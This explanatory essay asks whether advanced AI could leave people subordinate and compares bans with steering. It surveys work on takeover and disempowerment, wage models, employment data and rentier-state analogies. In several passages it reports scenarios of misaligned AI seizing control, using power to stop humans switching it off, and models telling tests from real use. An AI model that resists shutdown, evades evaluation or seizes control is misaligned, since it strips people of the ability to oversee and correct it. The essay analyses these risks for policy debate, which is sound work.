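# Could advanced AI leave humans in subordination, and should its development be banned or steered?

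## What does it mean to be subordinate to AI, and what are the policy options?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work that otherwise requires people to think, such as writing, programming or planning. The current dispute is about general-purpose AI, meaning models that can perform a wide variety of tasks, unlike older programs that only played chess or sorted post. Companies such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, sell access to these models and keep building more capable ones. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) reports that the number of organisations openly aiming to build machines more intelligent than any person has risen markedly.

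Machines that can do all the work might leave people subordinate, meaning alive, even comfortable, but without power over the decisions that bind them. Subordination is a separate worry from whether such machines will kill people or take their jobs, which public debate tends to focus on, but it is easy to confuse with both. Lawmakers and AI companies have proposed two broad responses. A ban is a law or treaty that forbids building a class of AI systems, permanently or until stated conditions are met. Steering lets development continue while governing its pace, safety, ownership and uses.

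### Subordination, poverty and extinction

People are subordinate when others make decisions that bind them and they cannot refuse or contest those decisions or replace the decision-makers. This definition concerns only power, not how well people live.

To be subordinate is to have no say in the decisions that govern your life and no way to remove whoever makes them. A poor citizen of a working democracy may struggle with the rent and live under laws she dislikes, but she is not subordinate, because she can challenge the government in court, campaign against it and help to vote it out. A wealthy person under permanent guardianship is subordinate. The guardian pays for a good house and good doctors, but also chooses where the ward lives, what the ward signs and who may visit, and the ward cannot dismiss the guardian. A kind guardian makes this more pleasant, but the ward is still subordinate.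 Extinction is a different outcome, because it leaves nobody for a decision to bind. It may well be worse than subordination, but evidence that AI is unlikely to kill everyone is not evidence that people will keep a say in the decisions that bind them.

The remedies also differ, since a cash payment helps the citizen but does not change the ward's position. The "others" in the definition could be machines or the people who own or command them.

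Disempowerment is broader than subordination. It means that people lose the ability to influence the decisions and institutions that shape their lives. They could lose this influence without becoming subordinate to anyone if nobody else gained it, for instance if AI made the world too complicated for anyone to understand well enough to direct.

### What "disempowerment" can mean

In *AI takeover and human disempowerment* (2024), the philosopher Adam Bales assumes for the sake of argument that AI systems will acquire a great deal of power and will not care about human flourishing. He asks whether people would then lose their own power, and shows that this does not follow automatically, because "power" has two meanings.

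Power-over is the ability to get others to do what they would not otherwise do, while power-to is the capacity to do a broad range of things. Illegitimate power over others leaves them in a worse position by definition, but one party's gain in power-to can also increase another's. For example, a researcher who cures cancer grows rich, and the patients become healthier and able to do more. The standard reason for expecting AI systems to seek power is that money, technology and resources help with almost any goal, which is a claim about power-to. Concluding directly from this that humans will be disempowered confuses the two meanings of power. The conclusion may still be true, but it needs further premises.

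Bales then distinguishes the kinds of loss that people might suffer. Domination is being subject to illegitimate power-over. Some power-over is harmless. A basketball coach, for example, decides who trains and who plays, but does so with the team's consent and for its good, so the players are not disempowered. Incapacitation is losing the capacity to build a flourishing life, including food, shelter, friendships and meaningful activity. Disenfranchisement is humanity's lack of influence, as a species, over the shape of civilisation.

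Disenfranchisement and subordination can occur separately. Bales imagines humanity keeping most of Earth's resources and running a flourishing society there, while AI systems control the rest of the Milky Way. People on Earth would be neither dominated nor incapacitated, yet they would have no say in nearly everything that happens. He leaves somewhat open whether this counts as disempowerment. It would not be subordination, so long as decisions made elsewhere in the galaxy did not bind anyone on Earth. The reverse case, in which a single human dictator directs civilisation with the help of obedient machines, is more troubling. Humanity would not be disenfranchised in Bales's sense, because a human would still be deciding. But almost every living person would be subordinate, so keeping humans in control is not enough to prevent subordination.

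Domination is the closest of Bales's notions to subordination, but the two are not the same. He discusses one view on which those with power over people dominate them unless they use it for those people's benefit, so the kind guardian would not count as dominating anyone. On another view, which he takes from the political philosopher Philip Pettit, the ability to interfere is enough, whether or not anyone uses it. Bales thinks domination in this second sense would plausibly follow once many capable AI systems ran crucial military and economic systems and had used them to gain wealth and political power. Subordination requires slightly more than Pettit's domination, because somebody must actually be making binding decisions, but it does not require harm.

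AI systems might go further and exercise such power to obtain human labour or to stop people from switching them off. Bales argues that they would have to be strong enough to control people but still weak enough to need their work or fear their interference. He calls this range the Goldilocks zone, and it may not exist. Force would also have to serve the systems better than trade. People under attack would retaliate, perhaps with AI systems of their own, so a self-interested system might prefer to hire people instead.

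A second argument does not depend on such a balance. AI systems could take the resources that people live on as a means to something else, even if people offered them nothing and posed no threat. Whether they would do so depends on how far-reaching their goals are. A trading program that must advise on one share purchase within the next minute has little use for the world's farmland, but one that must make as much money as possible, forever, might have a use for every resource. Whether developers will end up with systems of the second kind is an empirical question that Bales does not claim to settle.

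Bales concludes that the case for radical disempowerment is relatively strong if one grants the assumptions of its best-known proponents, Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, but that existing arguments for those assumptions are speculative. He says the matter "remains unsettled". That seems fair, but his conclusion covers only part of the subject. He deliberately leaves out cases where some people use AI to overpower others and cases where human influence fades without any AI seeking power, so doubts about a takeover do not extend to those cases.

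The choice of meaning also affects comparisons between authors. In *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, Dung concludes that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100, and he gives human extinction as an example of disempowerment. Bales sets extinction aside, so their conclusions are not rival estimates of the same event.

### Three routes

Under full automation, machines could do every economically useful task at least as well and as cheaply as people, so employers and governments would no longer depend on human work. People might lose influence through many small replacements, without any seizure of power. Researchers call this process gradual disempowerment.

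AI systems could seize control. Dung expects this of misaligned systems (those that do not pursue what their developers or users intend), reasoning that disempowering humanity would serve a large range of misaligned goals.

People could also hand control to AI systems, all at once or gradually, because the systems make decisions faster or better, or because competitors have already done so.

These routes can overlap in practice. A government that delegates its planning to AI because its officials cannot keep up is on the handover route, and is also moving towards not needing those officials. Alignment protects against only some forms of subordination. Amadori and colleagues, who write for the campaign group ControlAI, describe a "dominance doctrine" among experts who expect the first actor with sufficiently advanced AI to gain overwhelming power over everyone else. In that scenario, the AI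 does exactly what its operators want, and the rest of the world is subordinate to those operators.

The same experts use the term superintelligence, which has no agreed meaning. It generally refers to AI that far exceeds people across most cognitive tasks. Amadori and colleagues define it as AI that surpasses the brightest human minds in all domains, or even humanity's combined intelligence. President Trump added another sense in September 2026, when he told his administration to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in government documents, as Common Dreams reported in *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. A rule about "superintelligence" could therefore cover anything from a machine that nobody has built to an ordinary chatbot, depending on the definition its drafters adopt.

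### How far AI had come in 2026

More than 100 experts contributed to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, February 2026). The report found that AI agents, which carry out a series of steps on their own, could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a human about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. It also found that at least 700 million people used leading AI systems every week.

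The evidence on how much work AI does inside AI laboratories comes from the laboratories themselves, which gain from looking advanced. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June 2026 that models had gone in four years from barely managing a coherent line of code to writing "most of the code at major AI companies". His claim is about writing code, which is different from deciding what to build.

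The half-hour figure is better sourced but will go out of date sooner. It roughly tripled in one year, so it has probably grown since February. Bengio and colleagues also described abilities as uneven at that date, with leading systems solving expert-level mathematics questions but miscounting the objects in a picture. None of this amounts to full automation, but it shows why people have started to argue about rules for it before anyone knows whether it will come.

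### From permanent ban to voluntary restraint

The policy options form a scale. They differ in what they forbid, in who decides and in when the rule ends.

| Option | What it forbids | Who decides | When the rule ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent ban | Building any system above a stated line, usually superintelligence | Legislators or treaty members, in advance | Only on repeal |
| Ban until conditions are met | The same | Legislators write the conditions; an appointed body judges them | When that body finds that the conditions hold |
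| Pause | Development above a stated level | A government, or companies by agreement | On a set date or event, such as the opening of a regulator |
| Movable capability ceiling | Any model above the current limit | Whoever has authority to raise the limit | The limit rises as confidence in safeguards grows |
| Licensing | Training or releasing a frontier model without approval | A regulator, one model at a time | For each model, on approval; the system of licences stays |
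| Voluntary pacing | Nothing in law | Each company for itself | When the company chooses |

Every legal option here must specify where its restrictions begin, and this is commonly done with either a compute threshold or a capability threshold. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. A developer can estimate it before training starts, so an inspector can act in time. But Bengio and colleagues found that improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after the initial training, which this count misses. A capability threshold is a measured level of ability that a developer may pass only after meeting stated conditions. This is closer to what people fear, but it depends on testing. Bengio and colleagues also report that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous ability could escape notice.

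The policy options differ clearly at the extremes but overlap in the middle. A ceiling that the authorities never raise is a ban. If an agency decides model by model whether a ban's conditions have been met, the ban is a strict licensing system. A pause that a government keeps renewing could last longer than a "permanent" ban that the next legislature repeals.

Actual proposals combine these options. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would permanently ban superintelligence and pause other advanced AI until a regulator has rules in place, after which developers would need federal approval to deploy such systems, as the Los Angeles Times reports in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Amodei, who favors steering, called stopping or pausing development "infeasible and undesirable" in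 an essay of 30 November 2026, which Common Dreams quotes in *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Yet he also proposed that companies might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successors, which would pause one use of that model. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. OpenAI proposed a movable ceiling the same day in *People must remain in control of the future*, but did not settle who would enforce it, as the Greek outlet InfoCom observes in *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

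So it is more useful to compare policies by what happens if the authorities do nothing than by their labels. Two laws could set identical safety standards and still differ on this. If a developer needs approval, no new model appears until the regulator acts, which may take a long time if it is slow or underfunded. With the same regulator, a model would go out by default if the authorities only had the power to block it, which is what Amodei asks for.

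Voluntary pacing involves no authority that could be slow to act. Anthropic moved the start of training for its next model from November 2026 to January 2027 and adopted a 14-day waiting period, while its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security*. The company can lengthen or drop either measure at will, and Amodei says that voluntary action will not be enough. A US executive order of June 2026 also relies on voluntary action, with developers sharing models with the government before release, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*.

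Most of these rules limit how capable a model may become or set how safe it must be. They fit the danger of a seizure of control fairly well, but they fit the other routes to subordination less well, because people could become unnecessary, or hand over their decisions, to systems that no one would call superintelligent. A ban on machines that far exceed people would permit machines that match people at a lower price, and those may be enough to subordinate workers or voters. A ban that starts at human level would cover many of those machines, but it would also forbid far more of what AI companies are now trying to build.

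## Would full automation leave people without economic bargaining power?

Bargaining power is the ability to get better terms by threatening to withhold something the other side needs, which for most people is their work. Machines that do the same work for less money could take this power away and still leave people well off, because what workers earn and what an employer loses when they stop working are separate quantities. Economists can use models of automation to estimate both.

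### Why wages can rise with automation and then collapse

Economists usually treat a job as a bundle of tasks. An accountant, for instance, enters figures, looks for errors and explains the results to a client. Software that enters the figures has two opposite effects on accountants' pay. The displacement effect lowers pay because the people who used to enter figures now compete for the remaining tasks. The productivity effect raises pay because the firm can take on more clients, and every client needs somebody to look for errors and explain the results. This second effect depends on tasks that only people can do. Once no such tasks remain, a firm that wants more output can buy another machine instead of hiring, so nobody will pay a worker more than the machine costs.

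Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, built a model of this process. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which they define as AI that can perform every task people can. They rank tasks by how much computation a machine would need, and machines take over harder tasks as computing improves. Let Φ be the share of tasks that machines can do, K the amount of machinery, L the number of workers and A the general level of productivity. If tasks depend on one another as strongly as they do in the authors' main simulations, total output is

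Y = A / (Φ²/K + (1 − Φ)²/L)

for as long as workers are scarce relative to machinery. Suppose there are ten units of machinery, one unit of labour, and A is 1. With no automation, output and the wage are both 1. When machines can do 70% of tasks, output is 7.2 and the wage has risen to 4.7. At 90%, output is 11 but the wage has dropped to 1.2, and at about 91% it is back to 1, where it stays. Workers then earn what they would have earned with no machines at all, in an economy that produces eleven times as much.

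In this example, the wage collapses while people are still needed for 9% of tasks. Those tasks are too few to employ everyone, so some people do the same work as machines at the same price, and that price sets everyone's pay.

In reality the amount of machinery also grows, and more machinery per worker pushes wages up. Korinek and Suh describe the outcome as a race between automation and investment. If some tasks always remain too hard for machines, then with the values they chose, wages keep growing as long as machines take over less than 18% of the remaining human tasks each year. Wages grow fastest when that share is 9%, so in this model some automation is much better for workers than none. Their four scenarios differ in how quickly human tasks disappear and whether they run out.

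| Scenario | Tasks that only people can do | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Shrink by about 1% a year and never run out | Rise indefinitely, while output grows about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | Run out in 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before the last task goes |
| Aggressive AGI | Run out in 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many go quickly, but a long tail remains | Collapse, then recover from about year 9 |

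With the paper's starting values, the wage in both AGI scenarios ends at a little over a third of its initial level. In a version of the model where workers differ in skill, a shrinking group of highly skilled workers earns more and more while automation devalues everyone else's work.

The main question is whether machines will eventually be able to do every task humans can. People who doubt this usually point out that technology has always created new jobs. Korinek and Suh reply that new jobs combine old abilities in new ways, so a machine with every basic ability could do them too. For example, writing instructions for an AI system is a new occupation, but it consists of deciding what one wants, drafting, reading and judging the result, all of which people did before. They justify the scenarios in which machines can do every task by noting that a human brain has finite computing capacity.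 That is a reason to expect machines to reach that point eventually, but not a way to tell whether it is five years away or a hundred.

### Restrepo's model of wages after AGI

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo examines where such an economy would settle in the long run. He assumes that computers will eventually be able to do every kind of useful work at some finite cost, including physical work through machines they control. This is what he means by AGI, and it is a weaker condition than full automation because a computer may be able to do a job and still cost more than a person. He also assumes that compute, the economy's total computing resources, will grow without limit, and that markets are competitive. Restrepo discloses that he has been a member of Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council since May 2025.

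He divides work into bottleneck work and supplementary work. The economy needs more bottleneck work to keep growing, and his examples include producing energy, delivering goods, advancing science and keeping a country secure. Supplementary work can stay at a fixed amount while everything else grows, without its price soaring. Arts and crafts, hospitality and design might be supplementary, and he suggests that academic economics might be too.

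In Restrepo's model, the supply of human skill is fixed, so bottleneck work that only people did would hold back the whole economy. Restrepo proves that the economy therefore eventually automates all bottleneck work. People may keep some supplementary work, because the compute that could replace them is more valuable elsewhere.

From then on, the cost of compute sets wages. If a computer can do an hour of a surveyor's work with $30 of compute, the surveyor can earn $30 an hour, because hiring her frees that compute for other uses, but no client will pay more. People who do supplementary work that nobody has automated earn less than the compute to replace them would cost, since otherwise replacing them would be profitable.

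If all work is bottleneck work, total output becomes

Y = A(Q + H)

where Q is the amount of compute, H is the compute it would take to reproduce everything people do, and A is the output from one unit of compute. Before AGI, computers and people need each other, so more computers make workers more valuable. In this equation they simply add up. The labour share, meaning the part of national income that goes to workers rather than to owners of capital, is H/(Q + H). Q keeps growing and H does not, so the share falls towards zero. Supplementary work does not prevent this, because its pay has a ceiling too.

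Labour's share of income could take a long time to fall on Restrepo's figures. He puts the world's present computing capacity at about 10²¹ operations per second and a human brain's at somewhere between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁸. Even on the lowest estimate, eight billion brains have about 8,000 times the capacity of all existing computers. Labour would therefore still receive most income at first if reproducing a person's work took as much computation as their brain performs. If AI needed far less, the fall would come sooner. Restrepo cites an estimate that computing capacity could ultimately reach 10⁵⁴ operations per second, which would make the human contribution negligible, but his result describes a limit, and he gives no date for approaching it.

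Workers' share of income can fall without their pay falling. Restrepo shows that total wages after AGI would be at least as high as before it. He reasons that workers could always set up a zone without AGI and produce what they used to produce. If the economy is efficient and they do not do this, they must be earning at least as much outside the zone.

The proof covers only total pay, so an individual worker's pay can still fall when machines take over her tasks. The fall is gradual if the algorithms exist but compute is scarce. It can be sudden if compute is plentiful and firms lack only the algorithm, because they automate the work as soon as the algorithm arrives. The proof also assumes that compute and human skill are the only scarce resources. A zone without AGI that needed land or metals would have to compete with the AGI economy for them.

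This result is compatible with Korinek and Suh's wage collapse because the two use different baselines. Restrepo compares AGI with an economy that has no compute. In Korinek and Suh's model, too, wages under full automation equal wages without machines. But their scenarios start later, when workers already have machinery that makes their labour more valuable, and wages collapse because full automation removes that advantage. Present-day workers are in this position, so Restrepo's guarantee should reassure them less than it first appears to. A better reason for optimism about pay is that AI might also do research. In one extension of Korinek and Suh's model, automated research raises productivity across the economy so much that wages recover after collapsing, even though the labour share keeps falling.

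### What a strike would cost

Bargaining power can disappear without anyone becoming poorer. Suppose national income is 100 and workers receive 60, a labour share of 60%. Total pay then stays flat while output grows by 20% a year, close to the 18% in Korinek and Suh's baseline AGI scenario. After 10 years output is 619 and the labour share is about 10%. After 20 years output is 3,834 and the share is 1.6%, though workers can still buy everything they could at the start.

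This result depends mostly on the growth rate. If output grew at 2% a year, roughly the historical rate in rich countries, 20 years of flat pay would leave the labour share at 40%.

A strike by every worker would be a serious threat at the start, because some essential tasks require people and output would fall to almost nothing. Employers would lose far more than the 60 they save in wages. But if machines do all the essential work by year 20, "we would not be missed", as Restrepo puts it. A strike would then cut output from 3,834 to 3,774, and growth would make up the difference in about a month. The owners of the machines would lose nothing, because the lost output is worth exactly what they would have paid the strikers.

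The low labour share is a symptom of this weakness, not its cause. The people who run a country's power stations earn a tiny part of national income but could black out the country by going on strike. A small group keeps its leverage while its work is essential and nobody else can do it. Workers could therefore have considerable bargaining power with a labour share of 1.6% if machines still needed human engineers. Even a 30% share would give them little power if machines could replace all of them at the same cost.

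People could still receive income from owning companies or from taxes on company owners. That would protect their standard of living, but it would not restore their ability to threaten to stop working, which has also mattered in politics.

### Does comparative advantage protect workers?

One reply is that people will always have something to sell. Under David Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage, two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything, because the more productive country should spend its time on what it does best. Benzell and Fradkin, in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, describe a version of this argument for AI. Even if people were like ants to an AGI, it could gain from trading with them, because time it spent on one task couldn't be spent on another.

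Restrepo accepts part of this. Compute is scarce in his model, so human work that saves compute always earns something. But he rejects the idea that people would specialise in certain essential tasks and leave the rest to machines. In such an economy, machine work would grow while human work stayed fixed, so the human tasks would hold the economy back. When one trading partner is vastly larger than the other, the larger one makes everything it needs and its costs determine prices. People would be like a very small country that sells at the world price.

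The principle doesn't guarantee that that price will cover food and rent. If a computer could do an hour's bookkeeping for 40 cents, a bookkeeper could find work at 39 cents an hour. She and her employer would both be better off than if they hadn't traded, but she might still be unable to live on her wages.

Whether wages would fall that far depends on what else is scarce. Korinek and Suh add an input in fixed supply, such as land or minerals, and assume it receives a tenth of all income. Wages then peak after about 10 years, and after 25 years labour is no longer scarce, even though machines can never do some tasks. Restrepo is more hopeful because he expects AGI to help expand the supply of land and energy. He adds that even without this, the combined total of wages and returns to land and other scarce resources would rise, though this would be little help to tenants, who pay for land but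 own none.

Comparative advantage protects bargaining power even less than it protects pay. The surveyor who earns $30 because the computer costs $30 may live comfortably, but she cannot get $35 by threatening to leave, because her client could replace her with the computer at no extra cost. The principle shows that trade with people would continue, and it is a good reason to doubt that human wages must fall to zero, but it does not show that people could influence the terms of that trade.

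### Will people keep paying for human service?

Customers may also prefer a person for some work even when a machine does it equally well. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs", such as those of priests, judges and lawmakers, and find that enough of them would keep wages growing even when full automation is technically possible. If people always spent a tenth of their income on human service, labour's share of income would level off at 10% instead of falling to zero, and pay would grow as fast as the economy.

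Restrepo doubts that customers would insist on a human at any price. He imagines an AI therapist that matches the best in the world, knows the patient perfectly, never tires and is always available, and asks whether anyone would still want a human one. He also asks whether parents would keep a sick child away from a superior AI doctor because it lacked "the human touch". In his model, a machine can make up for lacking the human touch with more compute, so the preference for humans raises the ceiling on wages but does not remove it.

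This is convincing for medicine, because patients mainly want to get better, but less so where the person is part of what the customer is buying. Someone who pays to watch two people play chess does not want a better game between computers, which is already available and cheaper. Restrepo also expects live performance and hospitality to remain largely human, though he attributes this to cost. If no amount of compute could substitute for some human services, his first assumption would be false for those services and pay for them could keep growing.

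Such preferences might weaken over time. Korinek and Suh cite two pressures from earlier work by Korinek and Juelfs. If AI judges proved demonstrably fairer, it would become hard to defend leaving decisions to human judges who make more mistakes. Robots might also come to resemble people so closely that customers couldn't be sure which they were paying for. A government could reserve jobs for people by law, and in one of Korinek and Suh's simulations, slower automation from year 14 keeps wages growing exponentially. The economy loses little output at first, but eventually gives up almost all the output that full automation would have made possible, so the pressure to abandon the policy would keep growing.

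Demand for human service would therefore do more to prevent poverty than to preserve bargaining power. Performers and waiters could earn a good living from customers who prefer human service, but those customers could do without them for a while. A strike by singers would disappoint audiences, but it would not create an emergency the way a strike by power-station operators does today. Judges and lawmakers could stop a government from working by refusing to act, but that power comes from law rather than the market.

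### What employment data show so far

Employment data can show whether displacement has begun, and for whom, but are a poor guide to how far it will go. In Korinek and Suh's model, wages rise for a while even in the baseline scenario that ends in full automation, so a healthy job market today does not rule out a later collapse. Conversely, machines could displace many young programmers even if humans never run out of tasks to do.

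The best-known evidence of displacement comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), who used records from ADP, an American payroll company. They followed a fixed set of firms, which together had between 3.5 and 5 million employees, from January 2021 to June 2026, and ranked occupations by how much of the work AI could do. Between the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest, up from a gap of 15% a year earlier.

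Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no comparable gap among experienced workers and no sign of widespread job losses. Total employment at these firms rose by about 6%, and by about 4% even in the most exposed fifth of occupations. The gap for young workers arose mostly because firms hired fewer of them, not because more left or lost their jobs. The decline was concentrated in occupations where people mainly use AI to replace tasks, while employment was flat or rising where they mainly use it to assist with tasks, much as the task model predicts.

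Base pay has barely adjusted, however. In both Restrepo's model and Korinek and Suh's, everyone who wants to work finds a job, and automation affects their wages. Real employers seem to keep pay steady and hire fewer people, at least for now, so anyone tracking only wages could miss the early stages of displacement.

*You're (not) Hired*, a 2026 working paper from the US Census Bureau, supports the finding with government records, comparing industries within each state. Employment of 22- to 24-year-olds in the most exposed fifth fell by 12% over the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, mainly because hiring fell.

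The main rival explanation is remote work, which spread during the pandemic in many of the same occupations. Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, studied 243 million new hires and 407 million online job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025. They compared how hiring changed in more and less exposed occupations, regions and firms. Taken alone, a large difference in AI exposure (two standard deviations) predicted a fall of about 5 percentage points in the junior share of new hires by 2025. Remote work alone predicted a similar fall. When they estimated both effects together, the remote-work effect remained, while the AI effect shrank sharply and was often statistically indistinguishable from zero.

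The timing is also evidence against AI as the cause of the fall in junior hiring. The Harvard economist David Deming told OPB, in *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder to get a job* (2026), that the fall began about six months before ChatGPT came out. The pandemic and AI could still have worked together. In *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, published in the newsletter Forked Lightning, Deming argues that the pandemic separated routine office tasks from the rest of junior jobs, which made those tasks easier for machines to take over.

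Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that their gap persists when they control for remote work, including with Lambert and Schindler's own data. They concede that some of the divergence predates ChatGPT, but say exposed occupations were back at roughly their pre-pandemic position by November 2022, so the later fall was more than a return to normal. They add that remote work does not explain why the losses are greatest where people use AI to replace tasks. This pattern seems the best evidence that AI has played some part. How large a part is much less certain, because the gap shrinks when they account for education and is larger in the ADP records than in national surveys. They call their results descriptive and do not claim to have measured AI's effect.

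Studies of unemployment give less support to the AI explanation. Rost and Stephany (2026) report in *Will AI Replace Juniors?* that Fairlie and Wu found no significant relative rise in unemployment among recent American graduates. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* notes that unemployment has risen over three years for young people both with and without degrees, although those without degrees are much less likely to work in occupations exposed to AI. According to OPB, a New York Fed analysis also found that AI did not explain the rise among young workers. These findings are compatible with the payroll gap, because a graduate who takes a shop job after failing to become a programmer is not unemployed.

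Results from outside the United States are similarly mixed. Rost and Stephany cite research on 110 economies that found job advertisements fell in more exposed occupations, but no more for junior posts than for senior ones. A German study that accounted for remote work and the recession found no statistically significant link between AI and young people's employment. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio and colleagues, describes national studies from Denmark and the United States that found no discernible effect on overall employment. It also reports that demand for freelance writing and translation fell sharply after ChatGPT's release, while demand for machine-learning programming rose by 24%.

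Rost and Stephany ran a survey experiment with managers at 1,435 German firms in mid-2026. They told some managers that the firm had a lasting need for help with standardised tasks, and others that the tasks required judgement and knowledge of the context. The second group was 0.54 points less willing, on a five-point scale, to use AI instead of hiring a junior. This fits a model in which machines take the simplest tasks first. The researchers had also predicted that managers would expect AI to increase hiring of experienced staff. Managers instead expected to hire fewer experienced workers and fewer juniors over the next two years, with a larger fall for juniors.

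These expectations may turn out to be wrong. If they are right, firms could come to need far fewer people without dismissing anyone. The first to lose bargaining power would be people who were never hired, who cannot strike because they have no job.

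## Would people who are no longer needed lose political power?

People who cannot strike can still vote, sue and protest, so losing bargaining power at work does not by itself make anyone subordinate. Laws and elections may be enough to make governments and companies pay attention to ordinary people. But full automation would weaken laws and elections too if they work partly because the authorities need people's labour, taxes and obedience.

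*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes the best-known argument that people's political power depends on their being needed. The paper was presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning.

### How institutions could stop depending on people

Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, states and cultures serve human interests tolerably well for two reasons. People control them deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and these systems cannot run without people. An employer needs workers who are well enough to turn up, and a government needs taxpayers with something to tax, so both have reasons apart from kindness or law to look after people.

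If AI replaces human labour and thinking, institutions lose those reasons to serve people. People's deliberate control over institutions then weakens too, because votes and purchases get much of their force from institutions' dependence on people. Institutions that already work against people's interests in some ways, such as a company that profits from gambling addiction, can use AI to do so more effectively. Losses in one part of society speed up losses in the others, until people can no longer reverse them. Kulveit and colleagues call this an existential catastrophe, a term that in this field covers both extinction and humanity's permanent loss of control over its future. They trace the risk to "the natural evolution of current trends and incentives".

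In the economy, automation weakens people as customers as well as workers. Companies make what buyers will pay for, and most buyers get their money from wages. If households account for a shrinking share of spending, companies will turn to buyers with more money, including each other. Shoppers can still boycott a supermarket, but the boycott matters less to its owners if most of their profits come from elsewhere. Company directors lose influence too. A firm whose directors read every contract is slower than a competitor that lets AI sign them, so directors who insist on deciding may have to accept lower profits.

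A state depends on its people because it taxes their wages and needs soldiers, police and officials to carry out its decisions. Those workers can refuse, delay or leak, which gives citizens some protection even where there are no elections. An automated administration would be faster and might treat applicants more fairly, but nobody in it could refuse. The law could also become harder to contest. If AI systems draft and apply more rules than any lawyer can read, a citizen challenging a decision will need an AI system to tell her what the rule is.

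A less familiar argument is that AI could weaken people's influence over culture. Songs, religions and political ideas have so far needed people to create them and pass them on, which somewhat limits how far they can drift from what people want. AI systems can now write, perform and converse, so material can spread by exploiting some human weakness, even if it does its audience no good. A movement to restrict AI would also have to compete for attention with AI-generated material that costs almost nothing to produce.

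These losses could reinforce one another. Suppose a logistics company automates its warehouses. Its profits rise, and it spends some of them on lobbying and advertising. The government gets more tax from the company and less from its former staff, so ministers listen more closely to the company. Media outlets that depend on its advertising present automation as progress, and ministers find it easy to subsidise more of it. People normally correct one system by using another, for instance by electing a government that regulates companies. That becomes much harder if the same change weakens voters, customers and campaigners at once.

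The weakest step in the argument is the claim that votes lose their influence when the state no longer needs the voters. No fully automated state exists to test this claim, so the closest comparison is a state that gets its money from something other than its people's work.

### The comparison with oil states

*The Intelligence Curse*, a series of essays by Drago and Laine (2025), is based on this comparison. They argue that governments and companies care about ordinary people because people bring in taxes or profits and can affect who holds power, by voting or by threatening to revolt. A rentier state gets most of its income from a resource such as oil. It earns nothing extra by building better schools, so it tends to invest only in what moves the oil to the ports. Drago and Laine expect governments and companies that get their income from AI to face the same incentives, and call this the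 intelligence curse.

They think AI would have a stronger effect than oil. An oil state still needs people to run its ministries and fill its army, whereas AI and robots could eventually do both. Rulers of oil states also have a reason to develop other industries, as Saudi Arabia is trying to do, because oil, unlike AI, runs out.

The comparison between AI and oil may be exaggerated in one respect. Oil in the ground keeps its value, but an AI model loses value as soon as a competitor offers a better or cheaper one. Competition could therefore keep AI companies' profits low and pass most of the gains to their customers. This would change who gets rich, but it wouldn't make people necessary again. Profits would go to the owners of whatever remained scarce, such as chips, electricity and land, and the government could fund itself by taxing those owners.

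Rulers with similar income from natural resources can treat their people very differently. Drago and Laine quote a comparison by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog between Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which both received slightly more than $8,000 per person from natural resources from 1995 to 2014. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand live births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog explain such differences by the threats rulers face, since a ruler who fears revolt has a reason to pay for public services. Drago and Laine doubt that fear of revolt would protect people from a government with advanced AI, because such a government could detect nearly every plot and put down an uprising with drones.

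Even Oman is a success only if judged by living conditions. Sultan Qaboos greatly expanded public services, but Omanis had no way to vote him out.

### Does oil weaken democracy?

The political scientist Michael Ross made the statistical case in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001). Using data on 113 states from 1971 to 1997, he found a strong association between oil exports and authoritarian rule, both within and outside the Middle East. Other mineral exports had a similar association, but exports of other commodities did not.

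Ross tested three explanations, and each has a counterpart in an automated economy. Governments with oil money can keep taxes low and hand out favours, so people demand less say in how they are governed. A government funded by taxes on AI companies could do the same. Oil money also pays for stronger security forces, which AI could make stronger still. Growth from oil may also not bring the social changes that tend to produce democracy, such as more education and more specialised jobs. If AI did the specialised jobs, people might have less reason to train for them.

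Haber and Menaldo, in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), objected that such comparisons cannot show that oil is the cause, because countries differ in lasting ways that no dataset records. For example, a country with weak courts may fail to develop other industries, which leaves it dependent on oil, and may also fail to become a democracy. Oil would then appear to have prevented democracy even if it had no effect. Haber and Menaldo therefore used data going back to 1800 to test whether, within each country over time, democracy declined as reliance on resources grew. They found no evidence that it did.

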